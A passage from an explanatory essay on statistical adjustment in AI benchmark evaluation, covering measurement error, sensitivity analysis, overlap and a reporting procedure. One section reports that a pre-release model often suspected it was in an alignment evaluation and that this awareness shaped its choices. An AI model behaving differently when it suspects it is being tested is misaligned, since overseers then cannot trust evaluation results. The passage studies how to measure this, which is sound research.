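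| Sample size | Correlations of the covariate with the predictor and the outcome | False findings at reliability 0.4 | False findings at reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The problem gets worse in large samples, even though the correlations in the table become weaker. More data reduce the random error in the estimate but not its bias, so the researcher becomes more certain of a wrong answer.

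The size of the bias is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that developers who use more synthetic text in training also give their models more practice on test-like tasks, and the two have a correlation r of 0.6. The synthetic text itself has no effect on scores, while one standard deviation of practice adds 10 points. Without adjustment, one standard deviation of synthetic text will appear to add 6 points. If the evaluator adjusts for a measure of practice with reliability ρ, the share of this false effect that remains is

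(1 − ρ)/(1 − r²ρ)

Adjusting for a perfect measure of familiarity removes its whole effect on scores, but a measure with a reliability of 0.8 leaves 1.7 points of the effect, and one with a reliability of 0.5 leaves 3.7. Most proxies for familiarity, such as whether a model came out after a certain date, are probably far from perfect.

Measurement error can also make one ability look like two. If two noisy tests measure the same ability, each can help predict an outcome after adjustment for the other, because two noisy measures contain more information than one. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 300 cases, reliabilities of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5 between ability and outcome, both tests will be statistically significant more than 65 per cent of the time. So if a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark each predict success at some job after adjustment for the other, that alone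 doesn't show that they measure two abilities.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend including the measurement error in the statistical model. A researcher with several measures of the nuisance can estimate their reliability from how well they agree. A researcher with only one measure has to assume a reliability, and should repeat the analysis over a range of values. In one of their examples, two versions of a personality trait, agreeableness, each predicted drug use separately from the other only if their reliabilities were at least 0.92. The reliabilities estimated from the questionnaires were 0.73 and 0.79, so the data did not support the claim that they were separate predictors.

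This remedy requires more data. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations with a strong confounder, detecting a real partial correlation of 0.3 four times out of five required about 80 cases when the covariate was measured perfectly, 180 when its reliability was 0.8, and 1,200 when its reliability was 0.4. The equal-training studies compared 56 and 61 models. With so few models, an evaluator who allows for measurement error will often be unable to tell whether an effect remains.

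### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Some common causes have no measure. Outsiders rarely know the quality of a developer's training text, for example. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such a cause would have to be to change a conclusion. In *Making sense of sensitivity*, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) start from a standard formula for the bias from leaving a variable out of a regression, which they summarise as the variable's "impact times its imbalance". Impact is how much the outcome changes with the hidden variable when the other variables are held constant. Imbalance is how much the hidden variable differs between cases that differ by one unit in the cause of interest.

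Cinelli and Hazlett give the example of a survey of refugees from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages held slightly more favourable attitudes to peace, by 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. People in the centre of a village might have been more likely both to be injured and to favour peace. If injured people were 25 percentage points more likely than uninjured people to live in the centre, living there would have to raise the attitude score by about 0.39 to account for the whole result. Cinelli and Hazlett find this hard to believe, because the villages were small and their centres and edges were much alike.

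The formula also accounts for the error in Q − 0.6N, where the hidden variable is the training budget. The budget's impact and imbalance are both √0.6, so the bias is their product, 0.6. The regression therefore subtracts 1.6 points for each point of familiarity instead of 1.

An evaluator who does not know the budgets can try a range of coefficients to see whether the ranking changes. Suppose model A scores 70 and its familiarity is 10 points above average, while model B scores 64 and its familiarity is 2 points above average. With an estimated coefficient of 1.6, the adjusted scores are 54 for A and 60.8 for B. With a coefficient of 1, they are 60 and 62. A takes the lead only if the coefficient is below 0.75, so B's lead is fairly safe if the evaluator has good reason to think the estimate of 1.6 is too high by no more than 0.8.

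Impact and imbalance are hard to judge when the hidden variable has no natural unit, as with data quality. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore also measure its strength as the share of the remaining variation that it explains. Their robustness value is the share that it would have to explain in both the cause and the outcome to reduce the estimated effect to zero:

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |t|/√df

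Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df is the number of cases minus the number of coefficients in the regression. Suppose models trained by a new method lead by 4 points after adjustment for computing power, with a standard error of 1 and 52 degrees of freedom. Then f is 0.55 and the robustness value is 42 per cent. If data quality explained less than 42 per cent of the remaining variation both in who uses the method and in the scores, it could not account for the whole lead. With a hundred times as many models, t would rise to about 40 but f would not change, so the result would be no more robust to a hidden cause.

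Whether 42 per cent is reassuring depends on what one knows about developers. In *sensemakr*, a tutorial for software that does these calculations, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett suggest comparing the hidden variable with a measured one. An evaluator might argue that data quality is no more closely related to the use of the method than computing power is. If computing power explains 20 per cent of the variation in who uses the method, an equally strong hidden variable unrelated to computing power explains 0.2/0.8, or 25 per cent, of the variation that remains after adjusting for computing power. Using 20 per cent instead would understate the possible bias.

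Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion, which gives people a specific number to debate instead of a general worry about confounding. It cannot establish whether such a confounder exists, and it does not fix an adjustment for the wrong kind of variable, such as a mediator whose effect the evaluator wanted to keep.

### Too few cases to compare

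All these checks need overlap, meaning enough cases at similar values of the nuisance covariate. Data from a chatbot that pads every answer lack overlap because they include no short answers. Awareness of being tested can cause the same difficulty in alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an evaluator might want to use regression to estimate how it behaves when it suspects nothing. But according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which leaves few cases for making that estimate.

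In 1,000 cases, that would leave 40 to compare with the other 960, which is about as precise as comparing two groups of 77. Suppose the model misbehaves in 2 per cent of the 960 cases and in 2 of the 40. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the second rate runs from about 0.6 to 17 per cent, so the model might misbehave no more often when it suspects nothing, or about eight times as often. The 40 cases may also be unusual. If they are mostly short, simple tasks, they contain little information about how an unsuspecting model behaves in long ones, and the regression has to extrapolate.

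A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this distinction and argues that Anthropic has published little about the effect on behaviour. On a stricter measure, which requires evidence from inside the model that awareness shaped a concrete choice, Anthropic counted 43 per cent of the transcripts in its automated audit of Mythos 5.2. That figure does not show whether the model would have chosen better or worse without the awareness, or by how much.

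Adding more cases of the same kind would help only slowly. Evaluators could instead write two versions of each scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible, and assign them at random. If the model suspected a test in 96 per cent of the first set and 60 per cent of the second, the difference in its behaviour between the sets would be evidence of how those signs affect it. If it suspected a test almost every time in both sets, no regression could recover from the results how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

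### A procedure to follow and report

Readers can judge an adjustment only if they know what the evaluator did. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* notes that researchers often write that they "controlled for" a variable when they did not. An evaluator could avoid this by following these steps and publishing the result of each.

1. Before the analysis, state which capability the score should measure and why the nuisance is not part of it. Choose the negative controls and decide what will count as a null result.
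2. Count the models or answers at each level of the nuisance. Make no adjusted comparison where there is little or no overlap.
3. Publish the raw scores, the adjusted scores and the regression equation, with an estimate of how reliably the covariate measures the nuisance.
4. Inject capability alone, nuisance alone, and both together in the proportions that training would produce. Report how much the adjusted score changes each time and how much it should have changed.
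5. Apply the same adjustment to the negative controls and report any difference that remains.
6. Repeat the adjustment over a plausible range of coefficients and reliabilities, and report which differences between models keep the same sign throughout.
7. If the adjustment fails the injection test or the order of the models depends on an assumption that nobody can check, publish the range of results instead of a single corrected ranking.
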